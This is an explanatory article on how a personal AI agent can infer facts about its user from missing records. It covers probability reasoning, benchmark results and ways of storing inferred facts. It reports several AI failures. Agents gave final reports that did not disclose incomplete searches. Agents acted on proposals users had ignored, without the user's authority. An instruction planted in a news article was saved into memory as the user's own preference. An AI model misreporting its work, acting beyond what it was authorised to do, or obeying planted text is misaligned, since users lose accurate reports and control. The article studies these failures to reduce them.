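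Gentner and Collins also wanted to know how people decide that they know enough about a subject to treat a gap in memory as evidence. They suspected that people go by how many similar things they can recall. Not remembering an elephant at the zoo would then be stronger evidence that there wasn't one for someone who remembers five other animals than for someone who remembers two. The second experiment found the opposite. Failing to remember an event lowered its rating by 1.32 points when the character recalled two similar things, but by only 0.63 when the character recalled five. One explanation Gentner and Collins offer is that the longer lists drew attention to what the character had experienced, and away from what the character would have known.

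An agent should not treat a large volume of records as good coverage. If Ines's inbox holds ten thousand messages about her work, the agent still has little evidence of whether emails about her car insurance would have reached it.

The principal would often have to get the information from someone else. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2011), in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*, sets out when the thought in his title is reasonable. The person must have heard nothing, and there must be a source that reports on such matters and reliably finds out about them. The source must also have had enough time to find out and report, and its reports must be likely to reach the person. *The epistemology of absence based inference* builds on Goldberg's account and describes coverage as good when, for a high proportion of the claims in question, the person gets evidence for a claim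 from the source if and only if the claim is true.

In Ines's case, the source would be Halden, which can be expected to send its customers a statement at least once a year. The inference could still be wrong if any of Goldberg's conditions does not hold. If Ines opened the account last week, Halden has had little time to send her anything. If she registered with an old university email address, the statements go to an inbox the agent cannot read. She may also have a mail rule that deletes anything from a financial company.

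Moore and Goldberg both rely on a premise of the form "if it were true, it would be known", which *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* calls the epistemic closure principle. For most facts about a person, the premise is only probably true, so the agent needs a way to account for that probability.

### Bayes' rule for missing traces

Bayes' rule works for missing traces as it does for traces that the agent has found. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the chance that Ines has no car is

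P(no car | no trace) = P(no car) × P(no trace | no car) ÷ [P(no car) × P(no trace | no car) + P(car) × P(no trace | car)]

The agent needs three estimates, and all the values here are illustrative. Before looking at the records, it puts the probability that someone like Ines has no car at 0.4. People without a car leave no car-related trace with a probability of 0.95. The figure is below 1 because some of them rent cars or help a parent renew an insurance policy. Car owners leave no trace with a probability of only 0.02. The result is

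0.4 × 0.95 ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.38 ÷ 0.392 = 0.97

The estimate of 0.02 has the most influence on this result, so it matters how the agent arrived at it. It might have assumed that it would miss an owner's insurance payments with a probability of 0.2, fuel payments with 0.2 and garage bills with 0.5, and multiplied the three. That is correct only if the traces go missing independently. A partner who pays for the car removes all of them at once. Suppose a third of the car owners in Ines's position have such a partner. The chance that an owner leaves no trace is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.02, or about 0.35, and the calculation becomes

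0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.6 × 0.35) = 0.38 ÷ 0.59 = 0.64

Reading more of Ines's own records would barely improve this estimate. Even if the agent could detect every owner who pays for her own car, the probability would rise only to 0.66. The agent would learn more by finding out whether Ines shares household costs with anyone. It could also look for traces that don't depend on who pays, such as a calendar entry for a car inspection.

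For Halden, the agent starts with a probability of 0.03 that someone like Ines has an account with this particular broker. An account holder would leave no trace with a probability of 0.10, and someone without an account with 0.98, since Halden may send advertising to people who are not customers. The probability that Ines has no account is

0.97 × 0.98 ÷ (0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.10) = 0.9506 ÷ 0.9536 = 0.997

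This is the highest of the three results, but nearly all of it comes from the starting estimate, which put the probability that Ines has no account at 0.97 before the agent read any of her records. The search still reduced the chance that she has an account from 3% to about 0.3%. The agent can measure how much the search contributed in each case by dividing the chance of finding no trace if the principal doesn't have the thing by the chance of finding no trace if the principal does.

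| Case | "No" before the search | Strength of the missing traces | "No" after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, if only Ines could pay for it | 0.40 | 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 | 0.97 |
| Car, if a partner may pay | 0.40 | 0.95 ÷ 0.35 = 2.7 | 0.64 |
| Halden account | 0.97 | 0.98 ÷ 0.10 = 9.8 | 0.997 |

The missing car payments are much stronger evidence than the missing Halden mail if nobody else could be paying, but much weaker if a partner might be. An agent that looked only at the final probabilities would not notice this and might think it had investigated Halden most thoroughly.

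The 3% starting estimate applies to someone like Ines before she has said anything about Halden. Someone who asks her agent to sell the shares in her Halden account is far more likely to have an account there, so the agent cannot reuse the 0.997 once Ines makes that request.

The coverage rule is one extreme case of this calculation. If a car always left a trace and the agent had read everywhere the trace could be, the agent would be sure to find it, so finding no trace would make "no car" certain. At the other extreme, an agent that has read nothing finds no trace whether or not Ines has a car, so its estimate stays at 0.4. Most cases lie in between. For example, if every owner gets exactly one insurance email and the agent has read a random half of the inbox, it would miss an owner's email half the time.

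The agent can partly check its estimates against things it knows Ines has. If she has told it about her gym, her phone contract and her pension, it can see whether it would have found each one from the records alone. If it finds no trace of her pension there, it should not assume that it would have found a brokerage account.

### Records that are missing for a reason

In the inbox example, the agent had read a random half of the messages. Gaps in real records are seldom random, and sometimes the fact that the agent is trying to infer causes the gap. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. Suppose Ines had a Halden account and wanted to hide it from a relative who shares her inbox. She would have its mail sent elsewhere, so the agent would find no messages about it.

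The cause may be more ordinary. Suppose half of Halden's customers get all their notices in its phone app and move money through a bank that the agent cannot see. The other half have a 0.10 chance of leaving no trace, as before. The overall chance that a customer leaves no trace is then 0.55. The probability that Ines has no account drops from 0.997 to 0.983, which makes the chance that she does have one more than five times as high.

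The agent's own design can also cause gaps in the profile. If a privacy filter like the one in Shaikh and colleagues' system removes messages about health, the agent cannot infer from their absence that Ines is healthy. The agent could fill many such gaps by reading everything, but Ines would have less privacy.

Recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have long faced this problem. They usually have a record of what people watched, played or bought, but no statements from them about what they dislike. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, studied television viewing recorded by about 300,000 set-top boxes. A household that never watched a programme might have disliked it, not known about it, or been watching something else at the time.

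They dealt with this by separating what the system guesses from how much weight it gives the guess. Its guess is 1 if the household watched the programme at all and 0 if it did not. The weight is

c = 1 + αr

where r is how much of the programme the household watched and α is a constant, which they set to 40. A programme that a household watched once from beginning to end therefore has a weight of 41, while one that it never watched has a weight of 1. The system then fits its predictions to all the guesses, and errors on those with more weight cost it more. The unwatched programmes still matter because there are so many of them, but no single one counts for much.

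An agent can likewise treat a single missing trace as weak evidence that the principal doesn't have something. However, the method gives every unwatched programme the same weight, so a programme that started each evening just after the household's favourite show counts no more than one on a channel the household doesn't receive.

Later models are designed to distinguish these situations by estimating exposure, meaning whether the person ever came across the item. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, Charlin and colleagues, 2016) treats exposure as a hidden variable. If someone has not played a song, either they never came across it or they did and chose not to play it. The model estimates how likely each explanation is, using a prediction of how much the person would like the song.

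Suppose a listener had a 50% chance of coming across a song. If there was an 80% chance that she would play it after coming across it, then her not playing it lowers the chance that she came across it to about 17%. If there was only a 5% chance that she would play it, the chance that she came across it falls only to about 49%. So if she hasn't played a song that the model predicts she would love, she probably hasn't come across it.

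This reasoning could mislead Ines's agent if it firmly expected her to own a car. It could explain away every missing payment by supposing that a partner pays, and no gap in her records would lead it to revise that expectation. The agent should estimate exposure from separate information, such as which accounts she has connected and whether she lives with anyone. Unlike a recommender system, which often has to guess what people have seen, the agent can keep an exact list of what it has read, as the softbot did.

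### A checklist before concluding "no"

An agent can go through the following questions before it concludes that the principal lacks something. The answers for Ines are illustrative.

| Question | Car | Halden account |
|---|---|---|
| What trace would it leave? | Payments for insurance, fuel and repairs | Yearly statements, and transfers to or from the broker |
| Where would the trace appear? | In the bank account of whoever pays, and in the mail of the policyholder | In the inbox that she registered with, and in the bank account that she linked |
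| Has the agent read all of that place? | Yes for her current account and main inbox, except for messages she deleted | Yes for the same account and inbox, but not for any others |
| Over what period? | Three years, which should include several insurance renewals | Three years, which is too short to show when she might have opened an account |
| Who else could hold the trace? | A partner, an employer or a leasing company | A second bank, an old email address or Halden's own app |

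If the agent cannot answer one of these questions, it cannot reliably estimate how often the fact would leave no trace, so it should leave the entry as "unknown". The period the records cover also limits what the agent can conclude. Three years of records with no trace of a Halden account are reasonable evidence that Ines doesn't have one now. They are much weaker evidence that she never had one, because she could have opened an account at 20 and closed it at 25, before the records begin.

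## How often inferred facts are wrong, and how to measure it

The probabilities for Ines's car and her Halden account are illustrative. They show how an agent can reason about missing traces, but not how often a real agent is wrong. Researchers have measured two mistakes that an agent could make with her records: answering "no" when its coverage does not justify it, and adding details about her that the records don't support.

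### Unjustified "no" answers

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA to find out whether language models follow the coverage rule. Its core is 2,500 pairs of items. As in the conference example, the two items in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the source. If the titles come from a "master index", the correct answer is "no". If they come from a "highlights digest", it is "unknown". A model that always gives the same answer gets half the items right, but never both items in a pair.

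Without guidance on the rule, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B over-closed on 37%, 41% and 76% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown". They under-closed less often, on 22%, 12% and 1% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". They got both questions right in 43%, 48% and 23% of the pairs.

The models did worst when the wording only implied that a source was partial, as "highlights digest" does. Under the four main sets of instructions, they answered at most 28% of these questions correctly, compared with at least 82% for the matching complete sources. Gemma got none right under three of the four sets. An agent will often encounter sources like this. If Ines's banking app has an "activity feed" of selected transactions, a model could easily mistake it for her full statement.

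Min and colleagues also tried to correct the errors through instructions. Each cell in the table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37%, 22% | 41%, 12% | 76%, 1% |
| The coverage rule | 27%, 13% | 13%, 20% | 45%, 5% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28%, 4% | 12%, 8% | 25%, 5% |
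| The rule, with "unknown" when uncertain | 13%, 31% | 12%, 22% | 31%, 7% |
| The rule, with a second look at the first answer | 9%, 42% | 17%, 13% | 52%, 2% |

The rule and step-by-step reasoning helped overall, and together they raised the share of fully correct pairs to 68%, 80% and 71%. Most of the other changes reduced one error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. The second look brought Qwen to 58% correct where partial coverage was only implied, the best result of any model. But its score on the matching complete sources fell to 54%, which is little better than a coin toss.

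These instructions mostly changed how readily a model said "no", without making it much better at telling a complete source from a partial one. In another version of the test, models had to state what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence covered the whole question. In 45% to 72% of the cases where a model got the last part wrong, depending on the model, its first mistake was in describing what the evidence covered. A model that mistakes a digest for a full index can apply the coverage rule correctly and still wrongly answer "no".

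An agent can avoid much of this problem by keeping a list of what it has read and telling the model whether each source is complete. The models got 95% to 100% of the pairs right when they had the rule, reasoned step by step, and were told explicitly which sources were complete and which were partial.

Results on real documents also depended on how clearly the text showed its limits. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models were right at least 85% of the time on every version of the drug labels. Lists of conference papers were harder. Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even with the full index, while Gemma almost always answered "no".

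An agent's error rate will also depend on how often its evidence is partial. Half the questions in the paired test came with complete evidence, which is probably more than an agent gets from a mailbox. Suppose Ines's agent has complete evidence for only 20 of every 100 such questions and makes errors at the same rates as Claude Haiku 4.5 without guidance. It would give about 18 justified "no" answers and 33 unjustified ones, so nearly two thirds of its "no" answers would be unjustified. Many of the unjustified answers would still be true, because most people have no account with most brokers. CROWN-QA measures whether the evidence justifies a "no", which is a stricter standard than whether the "no" is true.

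### Noticing what is missing

Models also have trouble spotting omissions when they have the complete text to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each with a copy that had about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing.

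When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. They suspect that models have more trouble spotting removed lines because the attention mechanism links pieces of text to one another, and a gap gives it nothing to link to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an agent that has to notice a single missing yearly insurance payment.

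These models date from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary program can compare two texts line by line without mistakes. An agent's task is harder, because there is no second copy of Ines's records showing what they would contain if she owned a car. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to the agent's. It tested AI judges that check a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%.

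Fox and colleagues did not get a usable detector by rewording the instructions. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but one version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of the correct notes. An agent can similarly replace the open question "is anything missing from these records?" with specific ones, such as "is there a payment to a car insurer?"

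The agent also has to read the records it has access to, and even recent models often skip much of the material without mentioning it. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to search collections of thousands of documents for every one that met a condition. GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of the relevant documents, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 82%. All three judged individual documents well, with F1 scores of 93% to 94% on samples of 100. The two GPT agents mostly wrote filtering rules and ran them over the collection. In one run on 290,956 documents, 99% never appeared in the text that GPT-6.1-Sol read.

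In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' final message did not mention that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 noted that its results might be incomplete. It usually divided the documents among smaller models, which made its searches more thorough but expensive. A simple program that had a cheap model read every document found almost as many relevant documents (81%) at about a tenth of the cost, although more of its results were irrelevant.

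If Ines's agent reports that it "searched her mail" for car insurance, the report is poor evidence of how much of her mail it read. The software around the model should therefore log which messages the model has read.

### Invented details about a person

Over-inference means asserting something about a person that the evidence does not support. MirageBench, the test in *The Personalization Mirage*, measures it with 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three statements, for example, that the person is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The model then does six tasks for this person: write a dating profile, plan a weekend trip, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the person's home, and say what stresses the person most.

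A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim in the responses into one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The person said it | The climber enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | It follows in one common-sense step | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | It comes from a group the person belongs to | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design |
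| Fabricated | Nothing supports it | The climber wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure |

The researchers counted stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. For 95% of 400 claims, a human annotator who did not know the judge's labels agreed with the judge on whether the claim was over-inference.

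The rate depended more on the task than on the model. It averaged 27% for choosing a gift, where a climber can be given climbing equipment, and 58% for describing the home (the abstract gives 59%). The request for a home description began "Describe what you think", and the one for a letter of recommendation told the model to make it convincing. Anyone who answers such requests from three facts has to make something up. The scoring was also strict. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated because it was not among the three facts.

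An unsupported claim may still be true, so the over-inference rate is not a rate of false statements. For example, a guess that a software engineer lives in a modern flat will often be right. The judge separately compared the claims with the full profiles, but the researchers did not publish how many unsupported claims were true. Reasonable inferences can also be false, like the conclusion that Ines lives at the address on her electricity bill when she is the landlord.

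The models made far fewer incorrect claims when the researchers only asked them to list what they could infer from the three statements. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. The lists could include facts the person had stated outright, which makes a low rate easier to achieve. Still, listing inferences is more like building a profile than writing a dating advertisement is. An agent could keep profile-building separate from writing, so that nothing it makes up for a letter ends up in the profile.

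### Whether models can report their own errors

The 12 models also classified the claims in their own responses. Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. For example, Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate, 13%, and the highest rate according to the judge, 49%. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relation. With only 12 models, several from the same companies, this is weak evidence that models with lower self-reported rates over-infer more. It is still a reason not to choose a model for its low self-reported rate.

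Self-checks were more useful for comparing responses from a single model. The researchers tested whether the error rate from a model's self-check of a response could identify the responses in which the judge found more over-inference than usual. The AUC ranged from 0.58, barely better than guessing, to 0.83, and was above 0.7 for nine of the 12 models. An agent could therefore use a model's self-checks to decide which entries to review first.

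In a small pilot, 12 models each updated a stored profile of their inferences over eight rounds of conversation with two invented people. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and nine of the 12 models added attributes at a nearly steady rate. Some growth was inevitable because the instructions told the models not to remove entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Still, growth varied widely under the same instructions, and GPT-5.4 nano's profile hardly grew. With only two invented people, the pilot cannot show how fast a real user's profile would fill with guesses or how many of those guesses would be false.

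### Older models and invented people

CROWN-QA covers three small models, and the strongest models in MirageBench, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models may well do better, but the MirageBench results do not suggest a simple trend. GPT-5.4 nano over-inferred slightly less than the larger GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek's "pro" model over-inferred slightly more than its "flash" model. Anyone building an agent should rerun the tests on the model it will use.

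A model may also give different answers to the same question. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,088 facts about 100 invented people, hidden in synthetic messages and calendars. Models had to combine at least two items, such as a pharmacy pickup and a co-payment, to work out each fact. Cheaper models answered 48% to 62% of the questions correctly. The strongest model tested answered 75.5% correctly, but only 34.7% correctly in all three attempts. If Ines's agent inferred on Monday that she has no car, it might reach a different conclusion from the same records on Tuesday.

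Synthetic records make such tests possible without reading anyone's mail, but they are tidier than real ones. Brown and colleagues kept a set of messages only if another model could recover the hidden facts from it, so every question has an answer in the messages, while a real inbox may contain no evidence either way. There are also no facts about an invented person beyond what the generator wrote, so if a model concludes that the person has a sister and the profile mentions no siblings, nobody can say whether it is right.

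Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract lasting facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations. Among the facts they were unsure about, over-generalising was the most common fault (54%). For example, the model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another case, it attributed five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter to the user. The annotators were not the users and agreed with each other only modestly, so these figures measure whether a fact looked well supported, not whether it was true.

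In a small follow-up with 250 extracted facts, a second program checked each one and sent the doubtful ones back for revision. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences from their own chats, 77% of them as accurate and 7% as neutral. One error came from a job description that a participant had pasted into a chat, and another came from treating a one-off request as a habit. The participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the system picked the other half for their sensitivity, so the 77% is not a general accuracy rate.

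The facts that a deployed assistant stores may be more accurate than those it could infer. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an average of 84% of participants' real ChatGPT memories shared wording with something they had written. Shared wording helps to show where a memory came from, but not whether it is true. For example, a student who pastes in an exam question about Schopenhauer may end up with a memory saying that they are exploring his philosophy.

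### A procedure for measuring an agent's errors

No published error rate applies directly to a particular agent, because the rate depends on the model, the records and the facts being inferred. The agent's builder can measure its errors as follows.

The first step is to decide on a list of facts, with exact wording and dates, before running the agent. For example, "owns a car on 1 December 2026" is better than "is a driver". The list should contain facts that the agent would need for its tasks, and the agent must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each one. If the agent can choose which facts to state, it can get a high score by stating easy ones and skipping harder ones, such as the home address.

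The next step is to find people who agree to share their records, and to ask them for the true answers before they see the agent's. Monteiro and Radway's participants instead rated conclusions the system had already drawn. Such ratings reveal false statements but not the facts the system missed, and people may agree too easily with a vague statement about themselves. Participants should check their own papers for facts they may have forgotten, such as old accounts. They also need protection. Radway and colleagues let theirs choose which data to share, and deleted the data and all the inferences afterwards.

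The agent should then answer the same questions from complete and partial copies of each person's records, like the pairs in CROWN-QA. Suppose a participant owns a car and pays for it from a second bank account. Asked whether the participant owns a car, the agent should answer "yes" when it has both accounts. If the testers remove the second account and every other trace of the car, it should answer "unknown". For someone without a car, the correct answer is "no" from the complete copy and "unknown" from the partial one. Some of the partial copies should state that an account is missing and others should only imply it, because implied gaps were much harder for the models in CROWN-QA.

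The testers should also check how the agent reached each "no". *GroundEval* (2026) includes questions about things that never happened, such as whether anyone wrote a review after an incident. An agent gets full credit only if it looked where the review should have been. An agent that denies a Halden account without opening the bank records has made a lucky guess. It also helps to record separately whether the agent noticed that information was missing and what it answered. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models may recognise that a question lacks information and still give a definite answer.

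An evaluation should report errors separately for each fact. A false positive is a "yes" when the truth is "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The table shows illustrative results for car ownership among 200 people.

| | Agent answers "yes" | Agent answers "no" | Agent answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 people with a car | 96 | 6 | 18 |
| 80 people without a car | 4 | 60 | 16 |

The false negative rate is 6 in 120 and the false positive rate is 4 in 80, so both are 5%. But six of the 66 people for whom the agent answered "no" have a car, which is 9%. The agent needs the 9% figure when it is about to act on a "no", for example by warning Ines that she has no car to park. The report should also give the number of "unknown" answers, because an agent can avoid every error by always answering "unknown".

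Overall accuracy is especially misleading for rare facts. If two of the 200 people have a Halden account, an agent that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but misses both account holders. The testers should recruit more account holders, then recalculate what share of "no" answers would be wrong in the population the agent will serve, where account holders are rarer.

Comparing an agent's inferences with simple guesses shows how much the records contributed. *When Ads Become Profiles* used two baselines drawn from Australian census figures. One always gave the most common answer, and the other picked answers at random in proportion to how common they were. If an agent does no better than these at telling who rents their home, it has learned nothing useful about renting from the records.

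The last step is to check calibration by grouping the agent's answers according to their confidence. Among 50 answers with a confidence of about 0.9, roughly 45 should be correct. If only 38 are, the agent is overconfident, because such a large shortfall would rarely happen by chance. The testers should do this separately for "yes" and "no" answers, since an agent may be well calibrated about traces it has found but not about missing ones. They should also run every question several times and report how often the answer changes.

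### How many trials are enough

An agent that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without an error. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score in 300 trials therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. An agent that drew 2,000 conclusions a year about the people it works for could still get 20 of them wrong.

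When a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After a perfect score in 100 trials, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

The limit applies only to errors that the trials could have revealed. If 300 people take part and 30 of them have a brokerage account, only those 30 can produce a false negative. Even if none of them does, the false negative rate could still be nearly 10%.

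The trials also have to be independent. Thirty facts about each of ten people make 300 answers, but if one person shares a bank account with a partner, the agent may get many of that person's 30 facts wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the agent gets either everything or nothing right about a person, the test has only ten independent trials. A perfect score would then be consistent with the agent being wrong about up to 26% of people. It is therefore better to test more people and ask fewer questions about each.

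## Recording an inferred fact and revising it

Some of an agent's inferences will be wrong, so it should store each one in a form that makes mistakes easy to find and correct. If Ines's agent wrote only "no car", neither of them could tell six months later whether she had said so or the agent had inferred it from a single bank statement.

### The stored entry

The table shows what the agent could store about Ines's car. All the details are illustrative.

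| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ines owns no car on 1 December 2026 |
| Type (stated, observed or inferred) | Inferred |
| Sources | A search for car insurance, fuel, repairs and vehicle tax, which found nothing |
| Coverage | All transactions on her current account and all mail in her main inbox from December 2023 to November 2026, except messages she deleted. The agent has not read any other accounts or her paper post |
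| Confidence | 0.97 |
| Depends on | Nobody else pays for a car that Ines owns (she told the agent this on 12 October 2026) |
| Date of the inference | 1 December 2026 |
| What would overturn it | A statement from Ines, a car purchase, or any payment or letter of the kinds searched for |
| Corrections | None |

The coverage field matters most for a "no", because there is no record for the entry to point to.

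The agent could only justify a confidence of 0.64 when a partner might have been paying for a car. Once Ines has told it that nobody else pays, it can raise the confidence to 0.97. If she later moves in with someone, the agent can search the "depends on" fields for entries it needs to recheck.

### How provenance gets lost

*Provenance* is the link from a stored fact to the records it came from and to who said it. Assistants can lose this link when they condense what they read into notes. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a local news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's own preference every time. Gemini's later answers left out something critical in 93% of cases, compared with 21% when the article did not include the line. The answers of two other models, Luna and Haiku, did not change.

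An assistant's own suggestions can also become facts about the user. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which of their suggestions the user accepted. They call this ability grounding awareness, because dialogue researchers use "grounding" for the way speakers establish what they both accept.

The researchers built 160 scenarios around standing arrangements, such as an assistant's offer to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them, the user accepts the arrangement, accepts it only for certain cases, accepts it and later changes it, or ignores it. In the fifth, the assistant never proposes it. Each of the resulting 800 test cases has a history of 18 conversations over two to five months. The same request, such as a colleague's invitation to birthday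 drinks, then arrives in every version. If the user had replied "Perfect, make that the default going forward", the assistant should accept the invitation at once. If the user had ignored the offer and asked how to get grass stains out of jeans, the assistant should check first.

Chen and colleagues scored agents on pairs of cases that differed only in whether the user accepted or ignored the proposal, and gave credit only if the agent handled both correctly. Four models, each combined with four memory systems, got between 0% and 23% of the pairs right. With the full conversation history instead of a memory system, they got 3% to 14%. These scores include some luck, since Qwen scored 10% with no memory at all. Without memory, it had the same information in both cases, so it could get both right only through random variation between runs.

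A memory system that did well on other tests could still fail this one. MemOS, used with Qwen, scored 75% on a test of keeping up with changed facts but only 11% on this test.

Giving the agents more information often made them perform worse. When the researchers added the content of the assistant's proposals to the agents' memories, the agents carried out more of the proposals that users had ignored, in all eight combinations of two models and four memory systems. For Qwen with the memory system Mem0, the share of ignored proposals they carried out rose from 26% to 53%. It fell back to 29% when the researchers also added whether the user had accepted each proposal.

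Some of the errors began when the memory system wrote its notes. In one case, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference, and all four models later followed it without asking. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

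Other errors came later, when the information had to be retrieved or used. In 94% of the pairs, the system A-Mem preserved whether the user had accepted, but it never retrieved that information when it mattered. A short reply such as "Perfect" has little in common with a later request about birthday drinks, so a search by topic misses it. When the model was given the full history, 71% of the errors happened even though it had the evidence available.

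Ines's agent could make the same mistake with its own inferences. Suppose it writes, "As you don't have a car, shall I look up trains to Lisbon?" and Ines replies with the date she wants to travel. She has agreed to the trains but hasn't confirmed that she has no car. If the agent stores "Ines has no car" as a stated fact, it will later treat its own guess as something she told it.

### The Grounding Layer

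Chen and colleagues also built a remedy, the Grounding Layer, which works alongside an existing memory system. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. For each arrangement, the ledger records who proposed it, where it applies, what it replaced, which part of the conversation supports it, and its status: confirmed, scoped (accepted for certain cases only), pending, revised or rejected. An assistant's proposal stays pending until the user accepts it.

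Before the agent takes an action with consequences, such as a purchase, the software checks the action against the ledger. If the arrangement behind the action is pending or rejected, the agent has to ask the user. The software also looks up six related exchanges in the original conversation, in case the ledger is missing something.

The table gives the range of results for two models, each tested with four memory systems and with the full history. All ten combinations improved on all three measures.

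| Measure | Without the Grounding Layer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and ignored pairs handled correctly | 6% to 21% | 36% to 56% |
| Appropriate actions across all 800 cases | 55% to 70% | 81% to 85% |
| Actions taken without the user's authority, where the user had ignored or limited the proposal | 22% to 57% | 8% to 13% |

Part of the gain came from checking before acting rather than from the ledger. With MemOS, DeepSeek got 27% of the pairs right when it had the same checks and the original conversation but no ledger, and 44% with the ledger. For Qwen, the figures were 36% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

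Real conversations are also less clear than the test. Chen and colleagues found 395 assistant proposals in a collection of real chats. Users explicitly accepted only 7% of them and ignored 24%. For another 41%, they carried on with the activity, as Ines did when she gave her travel date. An agent should therefore keep an inference marked as inferred until the principal confirms the claim itself.

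### Facts that go out of date

Ines may buy a car, move house or open an account after the agent has stored its entry. How much confidence the agent should lose over time depends on how often such facts change and on whether it is still reading her records.

Suppose 5% of people like Ines buy a car each year. If she disconnects her mail and bank account, the agent's confidence that she has no car should fall from 0.97 to 0.92 after one year (0.97 × 0.95), and to 0.83 after three. If the agent keeps reading everything and would notice 98% of purchases, its confidence should stay at about 0.97 after a year with no sign of one. A formula that reduces confidence only by the fact's age, like the decay in the General User Model, gives the same result in both cases.

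People also mention events that make a change more likely without saying that anything has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take such events into account, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic philosophical discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but never says that her preference has changed. The models chose among five replies to a later message. When a preference had changed, one of the replies fitted the old preference.

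Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than random guessing (20%). If the wrong answers had been spread evenly, a quarter of them would have matched the outdated preference, but the share was higher for all 25 models. Two of the newest models could find what the user had said but had trouble working out what it implied. They did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

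These scores probably understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, which removed those where the obvious guess was right. They also treated the new preference that the generator had assigned as the correct answer. Some histories contained later hints of that preference, but a real chief executive might well still enjoy Socratic discussion.

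Li and colleagues also measured how often real events change people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly described an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of 470 events, 17.5% did so. An agent that replaced several preferences after every event would therefore usually be wrong, although it would miss these changes if it kept every old preference.

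An event should instead lower the agent's confidence and prompt it to check. Suppose Ines mentions that she is starting a job in Braga, and 20% of people like her would buy a car for the commute. The agent's confidence that she has no car should then fall from 0.97 to 0.78. It could search her recent payments for a car purchase, or ask her the next time the answer matters.

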